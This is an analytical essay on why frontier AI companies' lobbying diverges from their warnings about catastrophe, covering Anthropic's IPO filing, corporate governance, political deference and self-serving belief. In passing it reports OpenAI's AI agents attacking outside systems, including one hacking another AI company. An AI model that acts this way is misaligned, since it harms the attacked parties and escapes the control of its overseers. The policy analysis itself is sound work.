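The external-cost argument is weak for extinction, because shareholders would die too. Suppose 50 million people own a company's shares, mostly through pension and index funds. At $10 million a life, their lives are worth $500 trillion, more than 350 times what the company is worth. An executive who served these people's overall interests, and not just the price of their shares, would accept almost any rule that noticeably reduced the risk of extinction. Executives would also lose their own lives and families.

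The argument that an AI company would not bear the losses from a disaster is much stronger if the disaster kills a million people, since most of the shareholders would survive it. It is stronger still if a rival's model might be the cause, because the company might keep its customers or even gain some, and so would have little financial reason to support a rule that made everyone safer.

### What Anthropic told its investors

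A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on October 26, 2026, and amended it several times in November. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported that about 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages concern risk. In those pages, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

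Statements to the SEC carry more weight than speeches. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) points out that false or incomplete statements in a company's annual report can lead to fines, lawsuits and even criminal charges. The law on prospectuses is similarly strict. But a company is far more likely to get into trouble for leaving out a risk than for including one, so Anthropic's lawyers would probably have wanted a sentence about extinction even if its leaders privately thought the idea absurd. The researchers also searched more than 30,000 annual reports and found that 43% of companies mentioned AI among their risks for 2024, up from 4% for 2020. In the sample they read closely, most of those warnings concerned lawsuits and competition.

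As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic told investors that it would let evaluators work inside the company but wouldn't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. He also reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Five weeks later, Amodei asked for a law to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.

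The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants to automate its research under human supervision and wants the law to hold its rivals to the same limit. But investors have bought shares in a company whose plan depends on a process its chief executive wants to restrict, and a strict version of his speed limit would damage that plan. In the amendment of November 2, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" reach the point at which, under its own safety policy, AI counts as dramatically accelerating progress. On November 10 it said it had reached that point, based on what it expected from future models.

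Anthropic's IPO filing presented the company's views on safety as a business risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its warning that these views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic therefore told investors that asking for rules might cost them money, but the warning was part of a list that covered almost every other financial risk.

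Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised $75 billion in June. OpenAI is further behind. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that the company had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 but had not made a final decision on timing. The SEC doesn't publish confidential drafts, so outsiders can't compare what OpenAI wrote about catastrophe with what Anthropic told the public.

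### What corporate structure can resist

Both companies have legal structures that are supposed to protect their missions from investors. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. It states on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

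This duty mainly protects directors who want to give up profit. Shareholders would find it hard to win a lawsuit over a decision to support a costly safety law, because the directors could answer that they had also weighed the public's interests. But the duty doesn't force directors to support such a law, since they could decide in good faith that humanity was better off with Anthropic at the frontier and that opposing the bill would help keep it there. Delaware law also lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance these interests, so members of the public endangered by the company couldn't enforce the duty. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) calls this kind of latitude "wiggle room" in its headline.

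Anthropic has two further protections. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Outside investors therefore can't vote out the board for supporting a safety law, however many ordinary shares they buy. The Trust has less power over the founders, and might not be able to stop them if they put growth first. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not one for AI safety.

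OpenAI's commercial arm has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted at the time, the directors must set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety and security. As written, this is a stronger requirement than Anthropic's duty to balance those interests against others. But it isn't obvious that a letter to a governor about a safety bill counts as a question of safety and security.

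A share structure can give someone legal control of a company, but it can't make people keep working for the company or lending it money. OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the right to dismiss him, but it couldn't run OpenAI without the employees and computing power.

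### The claim that only profit-maximisers survive

Some people who work on AI safety think competition for funding will leave only profit-maximising companies at the frontier. They argue that staying there takes enormous computing power, which only large technology companies and investors can pay for, and that these backers will choose whichever developer seems likely to earn the most. A developer that gave up profit for safety would lose its funding to one that didn't. They expect the remaining companies' policy staff to oppose costly rules or shape them to suit their employers, perhaps without anyone intending to put profit first.

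The argument explains why good intentions might not last, and would justify treating the companies' policy proposals as ordinary corporate lobbying. But it depends on investors punishing even small sacrifices, and Anthropic's experience suggests that they don't. The company refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, Nolan reports, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nine months later, the company completed the largest share offering in history. A frontier developer can evidently give up some revenue without losing its funding, though a long pause would test investors much more than the loss of a customer.

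The argument is also difficult to prove wrong. Its supporters can say that a company is protecting its profits when it opposes a rule and shaping the rule in its own favour when it supports one. A more useful version would predict which rules investors will tolerate. They are likely to tolerate disclosure duties, which cost little, and to strongly oppose a limit on the pace of AI development that applies only to their company.

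Direct evidence of investors pressing an AI company on policy is scarce. Microsoft's part in Altman's return is a well-documented case of an investor using its leverage, but that dispute was about who would run OpenAI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that companies in the AI chip supply chain planned to put $26 billion into Anthropic's share sale. They would presumably lose sales if a law slowed data centre construction, so they have a motive to argue against such a law, but that doesn't show they have done so. Investors can also influence the law without going through the company. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, gave money to the political committee that campaigns against strict state laws.

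### Calling for limits before a share sale

Amodei proposed compulsory safety tests in June, the same month Anthropic submitted its confidential draft filing to the SEC. He asked for slower progress across the industry in September, six weeks before the public filing. If investors dislike safety rules, a chief executive who mainly feared losing investors would probably have waited until after raising the money to make these proposals.

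Companies may speak up because caution attracts investors, but Anthropic did not emphasise its caution in the document it wrote for them. In September ABC News carried an Associated Press analysis suggesting that the two companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital. Investors might well prefer a company that seems unlikely to cause a disaster or be surprised by a new law. Mowshowitz found, however, that in its document Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

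The requests may instead have cost Anthropic money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted in June that the company has to balance its shareholders' interests against responsible AI development. Investors could have read the requests as a sign that it would put profit second. Parekh describes how the valuations under discussion fell from about $2 trillion to about $1 trillion before Anthropic settled on a range of $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion. But the company's growth also slowed in the third quarter, which would have lowered its value whatever Amodei had written.

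The share sale went well. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares rose 17% on their first day to just over $97, while US stock indexes were at seven-month lows. That implies an offering price of about $83, above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had planned. The first-day rise is weak evidence of investors' confidence, because new American shares have historically gained nearly a fifth on average. The offering price is better evidence that investors weren't frightened, though nobody knows what they would have paid if Amodei had kept quiet.

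Investors probably paid little attention to Anthropic's requests for rules. Trump opposed new rules, so the requests were unlikely to become law soon, and Amodei wanted limits that would also bind Anthropic's rivals. A shareholder could reasonably expect such limits to do the company little harm. If so, investors didn't stop Anthropic from asking for rules, but we can't tell from the sale whether they would accept rules that reduced its profits.

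Anthropic announced its own six-week training delay on November 30, less than two weeks after trading began, so investors in the offering had already bought their shares. OpenAI's offering, if it goes ahead, would be a better test, because the company's leaders have asked for limits on superintelligence and buyers will know by then whether the new Congress intends to impose any.

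## Adjusting positions to whoever holds political power

AI companies depend on government. Their data centres need permits and grid connections, federal agencies are large customers, and officials decide which chips and models companies may export. Companies may therefore ask for policies that officials already favour. If this explains the gap between companies' stated beliefs and their policy positions, those positions should change after elections, even without new evidence about the risk.

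Asking for a rule in public is a slightly different decision from supporting it in private. It makes sense for a company when:

(rise in the chance that the rule passes) × (benefit of the rule − cost of complying) > cost of displeasing those in power

Suppose a rule would save a company $10 billion in reduced risk and cost it $2 billion. If publicly asking for the rule raises its chance of passing by ten percentage points, asking is worth $800 million. The company will ask if doing so would lose it $500 million in government contracts, but not if it would lose $1 billion. If the president would probably veto the rule, asking might raise the chance by only one point. Asking is then worth $80 million, and even mild displeasure from the government will keep the company quiet. So a company that fears catastrophe may say nothing because it is afraid of the government or because it thinks the rule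 can't pass.

### The March 2025 submissions

Early in 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) described the government as moving from risk aversion towards "full-throttle acceleration". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all replied, asking for more electricity for data centres and more use of AI by federal agencies. Anthropic suggested adding 50 gigawatts by 2027 and giving AI tools to every federal employee who works with text, images, audio or video. The companies had a lot to gain from the administration's goodwill.

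Their requests about safety had also changed since 2023, though by very different amounts:

| Company | 2023 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A licensing agency, and tests before release | A voluntary partnership with the government, and protection from state laws on frontier safety |
| Anthropic | Tests that a model must pass before release | More government capacity to test models, and compulsory tests if evidence shows critical risks |
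| Google | Existing regulators, with advice from a standards agency | Voluntary tests, and a federal override of state laws on frontier models |

OpenAI changed its position the most. In its submission, Lehane (2025) proposed that companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Those that took part would get protection from liability and from state rules like SB 1047. He counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and warned that a patchwork of state laws could undermine America's lead.

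In 2023 Altman told senators that licensing was meant for when developers approached artificial general intelligence, not for the models that existed then. Lehane's letter says that the American AI industry is now approaching it. By OpenAI's own account, the time for licensing had nearly come, but the company asked for a voluntary scheme instead. It also asked for state law to be overridden, which a footnote in the letter says would take an act of Congress. That request weakens a defense OpenAI could give for not asking the White House for a licensing agency, which is that only Congress can create one.

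Anthropic's change is less obvious but more surprising, given how Amodei now describes those years. Amodei (2023) told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* that new models "should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before release. He said this might slow AI development substantially, and that a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome". His evidence was a six-month study in which Anthropic found that models could supply some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He expected that, without safeguards, models could supply all the missing steps within two or three years.

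In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) said that its newest model showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025, Amodei said that the company's models might that year enable an unskilled person to do what otherwise takes something like a PhD in virology. Yet in the submission, Anthropic said only that the government should require tests "if there is evidence" of critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the capacity to gather that evidence.

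So Anthropic's request had become weaker as its evidence of danger grew, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument for waiting. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that the company concluded in 2023 and 2024 that transparency was the right approach. It may have reached that conclusion later in 2023, but it had first asked for something much stricter, so its record fits the argument for waiting less well than he suggests.

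Anthropic did not adjust all its positions to suit the administration. It asked officials to keep the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up, and to tighten limits on chip exports. It did not ask them to override state laws. When the final plan came out that July, Anthropic praised much of it but still called for strict export controls and transparency standards.

Google changed its position least, because it had asked for little before. According to the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?*, the company said in 2023 that it would rather have a central agency advise existing regulators than create a new department for AI. That November, Google's Tulsee Doshi told a Senate forum about the company's internal testing and watermarks, and requested no binding rule (*Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google*, 2023).

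Google's tone changed more than its requests. Doshi had ended by saying that everyone could be "bold and responsible". Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) said that policymakers had for too long paid disproportionate attention to the risks, and that this was "beginning to shift under the new Administration". Google may well have believed this all along and found a friendlier audience for it, though the statement reads like flattery.

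Trump's election can't be the main cause of these changes, because the retreat began before it. In the summer of 2024, with Joe Biden in the White House and Democrats running California, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Anthropic asked legislators to remove the bill's provisions for enforcement before any harm occurred. Competition had also changed by March 2025, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released its R1 model, which Lehane cited as a sign that the American lead was narrowing. The election probably still made OpenAI bolder about asking for relief from state rules.

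### Asking for oversight that the president opposed

The companies' behaviour in September 2026 is harder to explain as deference, because their leaders asked for oversight that those in power did not favour. ABC News reported that Trump was leading the opposition to the oversight Amodei, Altman and Musk wanted, that Vice President JD Vance had expressed caution, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson was largely deferring to the White House.

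The leaders may not have expected such a hostile response. In June Amodei had thanked the administration for an executive order that moved "incrementally" towards a larger role for government. But Trump made his position clear when he called the efforts a "conspiracy". Two weeks later the companies signed his voluntary accord, which was much closer to what he wanted. Amodei still repeated his call for government oversight in November, which looks more like compromise with the president than obedience.

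A more calculating company might have been thinking about the next Congress. The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and Democrats were pressing for a stronger response. ABC News reported that Senator Jon Ossoff was campaigning for sweeping action on AI and that Barack Obama was urging possible presidential candidates to develop a "very clear plan". Suppose a company expects to lose $2 billion by annoying the president, and to gain $4 billion from a more favourable law if the other party wins and remembers who spoke up early. It should speak up if it thinks the chance of that is above 50%. Speaking up in September is therefore evidence against simple deference to the sitting president, but it is consistent with a bet on his opponents.

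That bet would have been dangerous for Anthropic, which had already clashed with the administration over federal use of its models and export controls. OpenAI also had a Republican critic to worry about, because Senator Josh Hawley had just opened an investigation into how its AI system came to hack another AI company.

### The requests after the midterms

Democrats won the House and the Senate in November. Parekh adds that candidates for governor who ran on tougher rules for data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Within four weeks of the vote, Amodei published a plan stricter than his company's October draft bill, and it gave states more freedom to go further. Parekh argues that two of his principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger.

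The order of events weakens the explanation that Anthropic was adjusting to a new Congress, although this is what we'd expect if it were. Amodei had asked for compulsory tests and a government power to block releases in June, when Republicans controlled both houses. In October, before the election, Anthropic had also promised to revise the draft's language on state law after safety advocates criticised it. The October draft is the exception that needs explaining. The clearest new demand after the election was a power to block training and internal use.

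OpenAI didn't move towards the Democrats in any obvious way. Altman had said in July that he supported legislation to slow AI development, but Parekh points out that the essay Altman wrote with Brockman in November includes no role for government and no means of enforcement. If OpenAI had been trying to please the incoming majority, it would have been strange to become vague about legislation then.

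The election also shifted less power between the parties than its result suggests. Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house. His officials still control federal contracts, export licences and many permits. A company that cared mainly about those would have as much reason to please him in December as it had in October. The explanation therefore doesn't clearly predict what companies would do in November, so the stricter requests are weak evidence for it.

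### Separating political motives from new evidence

This timing is hard to interpret, mainly because too many things changed at once. During 2026 models became more capable, OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, the public grew more worried and control of Congress changed. These changes also affect one another. A serious incident can frighten executives, anger voters and make legislators readier to act within a few weeks. A sincere company and an opportunistic one would then ask for stricter rules at about the same time.

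Internal documents would be the best evidence of whether the companies changed their positions for political reasons. If Anthropic had drafted its new position on state law before election day, the election result didn't cause it. A memo recommending stricter proposals because of the polls would suggest a political motive. Hawley's investigation might make some of OpenAI's documents public, although it concerns the hacking incident and not the company's lobbying.

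Another way to test whether a company defers to those in power is to compare what it asks of different governments at the same time. In 2025 Republicans ran Washington and Democrats ran California, but the evidence about AI was the same in both places. OpenAI argued against separate state rules to both, even though California's legislators wanted such rules, which is evidence against deference. Anthropic was a little less consistent. In a March submission, it urged the administration to find ways to "encourage" companies to share more about their testing and security, and in September it endorsed a California law that would compel them to disclose such information. But by July it was already asking Washington for transparency standards too, so the difference didn't last long.

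Positions that lose a company political favour are the most useful evidence outsiders have of what it believes. Amodei publicly fought the 2025 attempt to override state AI rules without putting a federal law in their place, and the president later signed an order to curtail those rules. Someone who adjusted their positions to please those in power would have stayed out of that fight. OpenAI came closest to doing the same when it endorsed the outside reviews in the FRONTIER Act while Trump opposed legislation.

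### Asking only for what can pass

Amodei also defends Anthropic's earlier focus on disclosure by arguing that stronger rules had no chance of passing. In his June essay he concedes that measures like transparency laws and export controls "are not enough". A realist can ask for the same weak law as an opportunist, but the realist wants a stronger law and will back one as soon as it has a chance of passing.

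Congress's record supports Amodei. ABC News reports that in 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, and that little came of it. Even a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has repeatedly stalled. Amodei's 2023 request for compulsory tests also led to no law, so it was reasonable for him to settle for disclosure afterwards. This defence fits his 2023 testimony better than does his claim that strict rules would have been premature, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's hesitation over SB 1047.

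Feasibility also can't fully explain what a company leaves unsaid. A company has good reason to spend its lobbyists' time elsewhere if a rule can't pass, but it can still say that the rule is needed. Saying so has almost no downside unless it offends someone. Anthropic's March 2025 submission supported compulsory tests, but only if evidence of critical risks appeared. By then, the company either had real doubts about the tests or was being careful with a new administration, and quite possibly both.

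The defence doesn't work for the requests that OpenAI and Google made that month. A realist accepts a weaker rule than he wants because he can't get a better one, but both companies asked the federal government to stop states from passing stronger rules. They could still have been realists if they had asked for a binding federal safety rule in exchange. Instead, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership, and the safety evaluations that Google wanted the Commerce Department to create were also voluntary.

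## Self-serving belief and the "better us than them" argument

An executive can oppose a safety rule because they sincerely believe it would make a catastrophe more likely. They reason that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so the world is safer if careful people build it first. This may be correct, but it also justifies running a very valuable company, so the people who believe it have a reason not to examine it too closely.

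### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build powerful AI soon, whatever this company does.
2. This company is more careful than the ones that would take its place.
3. A company can influence how others build AI only if it is at or near the frontier.
4. So a rule that slows this company down may increase the danger.

Altman made part of this argument before OpenAI existed. On May 25, 2015, he wrote to Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He also promised that the new organisation would "aggressively support all regulation", so he evidently didn't think then that the argument counted against regulation. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

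Anthropic calls its version of this argument a "calculated bet", in a passage quoted in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026). The company says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders thought they could "reduce the overall risk from AI compared to what it would be" without the company. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top", in which rivals adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes and compete with it for staff who care about responsible practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies soon become much more interested in that practice.

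He admits a tension in this strategy. A leading company has more influence over the others, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

How much this matters depends on the numbers. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one of the existing companies builds powerful AI first, and 8% if a more careful newcomer does. If the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of being first, its presence lowers the overall risk to 16%. But if the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety work and raises each company's risk by a quarter, to 25% and 10%, the overall risk returns to 20%. If the existing companies then copy enough of the newcomer's precautions to bring their own risk back to 20%, the overall risk falls to about 17%.

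The three premises are empirical claims, as is the claim that the benefits outweigh the acceleration. The conclusion holds only for rules that slow the careful company more than its rivals. Before any acceleration, a rule that halved the newcomer's chance of being first would raise the overall risk from 16% to 18%. A rule that cut every company's risk by a quarter, without changing who was likely to win, would lower it to 12%. As in the two-company game, the argument gives a company a reason to refuse to restrain itself unilaterally, but not to oppose a law that binds every company.

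### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined a similar excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a scientist is offered a job developing chemical weapons. He thinks it would be better if nobody did this work, but he points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover judges the decision by its consequences, so he accepts that taking the job isn't wrong if refusing would make no difference.

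But he thinks refusing usually does make a difference. The scientist could do useful research instead, which the other applicant might not have done. If he takes the job, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. Refusing on principle also lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. AI executives face a similar risk of looking like hypocrites whenever they ask governments to slow the work their companies are doing.

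Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same way. The history of AI companies looks like such a spiral. Altman wanted OpenAI to be an alternative to Google. According to Fortune, several of his employees then left to start Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI emphasized commercial products too much. Musk later founded xAI. Each new company made it more likely that somebody would build powerful AI whatever the others did.

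A company can't dismiss its part in this because it is small. In another of Glover's examples, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm. As Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, he applies this to harms that build up gradually, but not to elections, where votes beyond the winning one change nothing. Competitive pressure on safety is probably more like the beans, because each release makes rivals hurry a little more.

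But Glover is also sceptical of people who refuse to take part merely to avoid doing wrong themselves, because others may be harmed as a result. If Anthropic makes a catastrophe less likely, closing it to avoid complicity would be a mistake. AI companies need more evidence than Glover's scientist does, because they claim to make things better, while he claims only to make them no worse.

### Motivated reasoning

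Motivated reasoning means reaching a convenient conclusion by judging welcome evidence more leniently than unwelcome evidence. It differs from the deliberate insincerity discussed earlier because the person believes the conclusion. A biased executive's private emails should therefore agree with his public statements, unlike a liar's. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls one form of this "moral seduction" and argues that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

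The best-known experiments on self-serving belief are about bargaining. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews several in which students read the same file on a lawsuit by a motorcyclist seeking $100,000 from a driver who had hit him. The researchers randomly made one student in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each student privately predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and the pairs then negotiated for real money. If they couldn't agree, they had to pay legal costs and accept the judge's figure.

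| What the students did | How much higher plaintiffs' predictions were | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: learned their role before reading the file | $18,600 | 28% |
| First experiment: learned their role after reading the file | $6,900 | 6% |
| Second experiment: learned their role, then read the file | $21,800 | 35% |
| Second experiment: the same, then learned about the bias and listed weaknesses in their own case | $4,700 | 4% |

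The first experiment suggests that much of the bias arises as people take in the evidence. Students who already knew their role read the file as advocates, even with a bonus for accuracy. The second suggests that people can correct for the bias, but only if they look for weaknesses in their own side's case.

Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* describes how Babcock and Loewenstein also looked for the bias outside the laboratory, by writing to the school board presidents and heads of teachers' unions in Pennsylvania. When asked which other districts were comparable to their own, the union heads tended to name ones that paid teachers more. This is weaker evidence, because negotiators may give the answer that helps them without believing it.

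Professionals show a similar bias. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five difficult cases. They told half to imagine that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half to imagine working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second. The first group also valued the accounts more favourably, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

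The eight-point gap is notable because the auditors had reasons to be careful. The consent form mentioned bias, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. But the cases were hypothetical and no client was paying them.

The researchers then tried to separate bias from lying. In an experiment with 112 members of the public, some acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a company. After giving a public valuation, each agent gave a private one and could earn $3 for coming close to an expert panel's figure. The private valuations were biased too, so the researchers concluded that the agents believed them. That seems likely, though some agents may have repeated their first answer because $3 wasn't worth more thought.

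### How far the experiments apply to executives

The experiments make it likely that AI executives are biased in their companies' favour, but we can't infer from them how large the bias is. Executives have far more at stake than the students did and have spent years in their roles. Their question is also vaguer, because the students were predicting one judge's award, whereas nobody can look up how much a safety bill would reduce the risk of catastrophe. But executives also face more criticism than the students did, which may correct some of their errors.

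People also choose which company to work for, so a favourable view of it may have come before the job. Research on practising lawyers has the same problem, since a lawyer may have taken a case because it looked strong. Stark and Milyavsky, who tested 468 law students at twelve American law schools, note that earlier studies had found both lawyers and law students prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgements when representing a client. The experiments avoid this selection problem by assigning roles at random, but researchers cannot do that with chief executives.

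Even a modest bias could change a company's position on a close question. In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, the bill was worth passing only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. An executive whose unbiased estimate would be 0.25 points would oppose the bill if bias lowered that estimate by just over a fifth.

Bias less obviously explains why an executive would keep warning about extinction, since the most convenient belief is that AI is safe. Altman did become more optimistic as OpenAI grew, but Amodei's warnings are more consistent with bias about the remedy than about the danger. He can admit the danger is large without threatening Anthropic's business, as long as he also believes the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier.

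OpenAI's emails contain an unusually direct example of people noticing this kind of bias in themselves. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman were negotiating with Musk and Altman over who would control a new company. They wrote that "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" had driven their decisions, and that they hadn't pushed on who would control artificial general intelligence because they thought their equity was good enough. They weren't discussing regulation, and they corrected themselves within the same negotiation. But both took the danger seriously, and by their own account money had still distracted them from the issue they considered most important.

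### Who leaves and who stays

A company's leaders could also be too optimistic even if none of them reasons badly. People who think the risk is intolerable tend to leave AI companies or never join them, so the people who set policy there are more optimistic than the field as a whole.

Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 6%, 10%, 30% and 52%, an average of 20%. If the two with the highest estimates refuse to work for a frontier developer, the average among the other three is 6%, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind. If all five estimates were equally well informed, the company would be underestimating the danger by a wide margin.

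This filter is clearly incomplete, since some people join a company precisely because they are worried and think they can make it safer. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a copy of the list of people who signed the July 2026 statement asking for help to slow automated AI research. It counts 1,134 employees of frontier companies, 267 of whom signed anonymously. Hubinger and Amodei have both estimated the danger at above 10%.

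So the filter may select more strongly for the belief that one's own company is more careful than its rivals. Someone who expects a disaster can still work at Anthropic, but it would be hard to work there while thinking the company makes one more likely. According to Frazier, Amodei left OpenAI because he feared it didn't take the dangers seriously enough. If doubters keep leaving, agreement among the remaining staff is poor evidence that the belief is true.

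### Karpf's criticism and Amodei's reply

Karpf thinks that Amodei believes what he says and has a conscience, but that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf's main evidence is that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. He also complains that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient.

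He is particularly suspicious of the plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. He expects that evaluators who do the same work as Anthropic's employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company it audited until Enron collapsed. The experiment on auditors supports part of this worry, since merely imagining that a company had hired them made auditors more lenient.

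Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block models. The share offering is also ambiguous evidence, because if Anthropic's presence makes the world safer, raising money to stay at the frontier is the responsible thing to do. But that argument is convenient for Anthropic, since it can justify almost anything that helps the company grow.

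Amodei gave his fullest defence on October 21, 2026, in reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's complaints, which include $500 billion of computing deals and the removal of Anthropic's promises to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Calvin also objected to the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei defended the computing deals as ordinary business and said removing the promises was necessary for flexibility. He accepted that the company could have handled the comment better.

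Amodei then listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against it, and that the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. The list also included Anthropic's refusal to serve companies controlled from China, which Anthropic says costs it significant short-term revenue.

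The list is good evidence that Amodei doesn't always put revenue first, even if circumstances forced some of the decisions, as Mowshowitz thinks. Its weakness is that none of the nine decisions made Anthropic lose its place at the frontier. A company that follows the "better us than them" argument can make many sacrifices, but it can't give up its place at the frontier.

Amodei also says that rivals follow Anthropic's example. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, he said Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework and that others followed within months. *Two Anthropics*, a blog post from May 2026, suggests that some of the similarity between large laboratories may instead come from each responding separately to the same regulatory pressures. But *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), which is critical of that strategy, concedes that Anthropic has probably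 improved some of its competitors' safety practices. If rivals copy Anthropic, they may also copy its decision to drop the promises to stop.

### What would show that a company lowers the risk

Evidence that a company is careful isn't enough to show that its presence lowers the total risk. Researchers would have to compare the world as it is with one in which the company never existed, and nobody can observe the second. They can test parts of the argument, however:

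- **Copying.** Rivals should adopt a practice soon after the company does, before any law requires it. Internal documents that name the company as the reason would be much better evidence than similar timing.
- **Acceleration.** The company's releases shouldn't make its rivals release dangerous capabilities much earlier. Their product plans from before and after a major launch would help to show this.
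- **Care.** Outside evaluators who test several companies in the same way should find that this one has fewer serious failures, including in models it hasn't released.
- **Influence.** The company should use its position to win rules that its rivals would otherwise have avoided.

The evidence for this argument is mixed. Anthropic could have released a chatbot shortly before ChatGPT but waited, partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI started one anyway, which supports the premise that if one company holds back, another will go ahead. But Anthropic was leading that race four years later, so a company can let a rival go first without losing its influence.

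Of these tests, influence over the law is the most relevant to the gap between companies' stated beliefs and their policy positions. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence also takes on a greater duty to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, Anthropic's help with SB 53 counts in its favour, but the weak bill it circulated in October counts against it.

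Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop", but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade him. The bargaining experiments suggest that the company should decide in advance what evidence would be enough, and should ask people who own none of its shares to judge whether that evidence exists.

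## Separate teams for research, safety and government affairs

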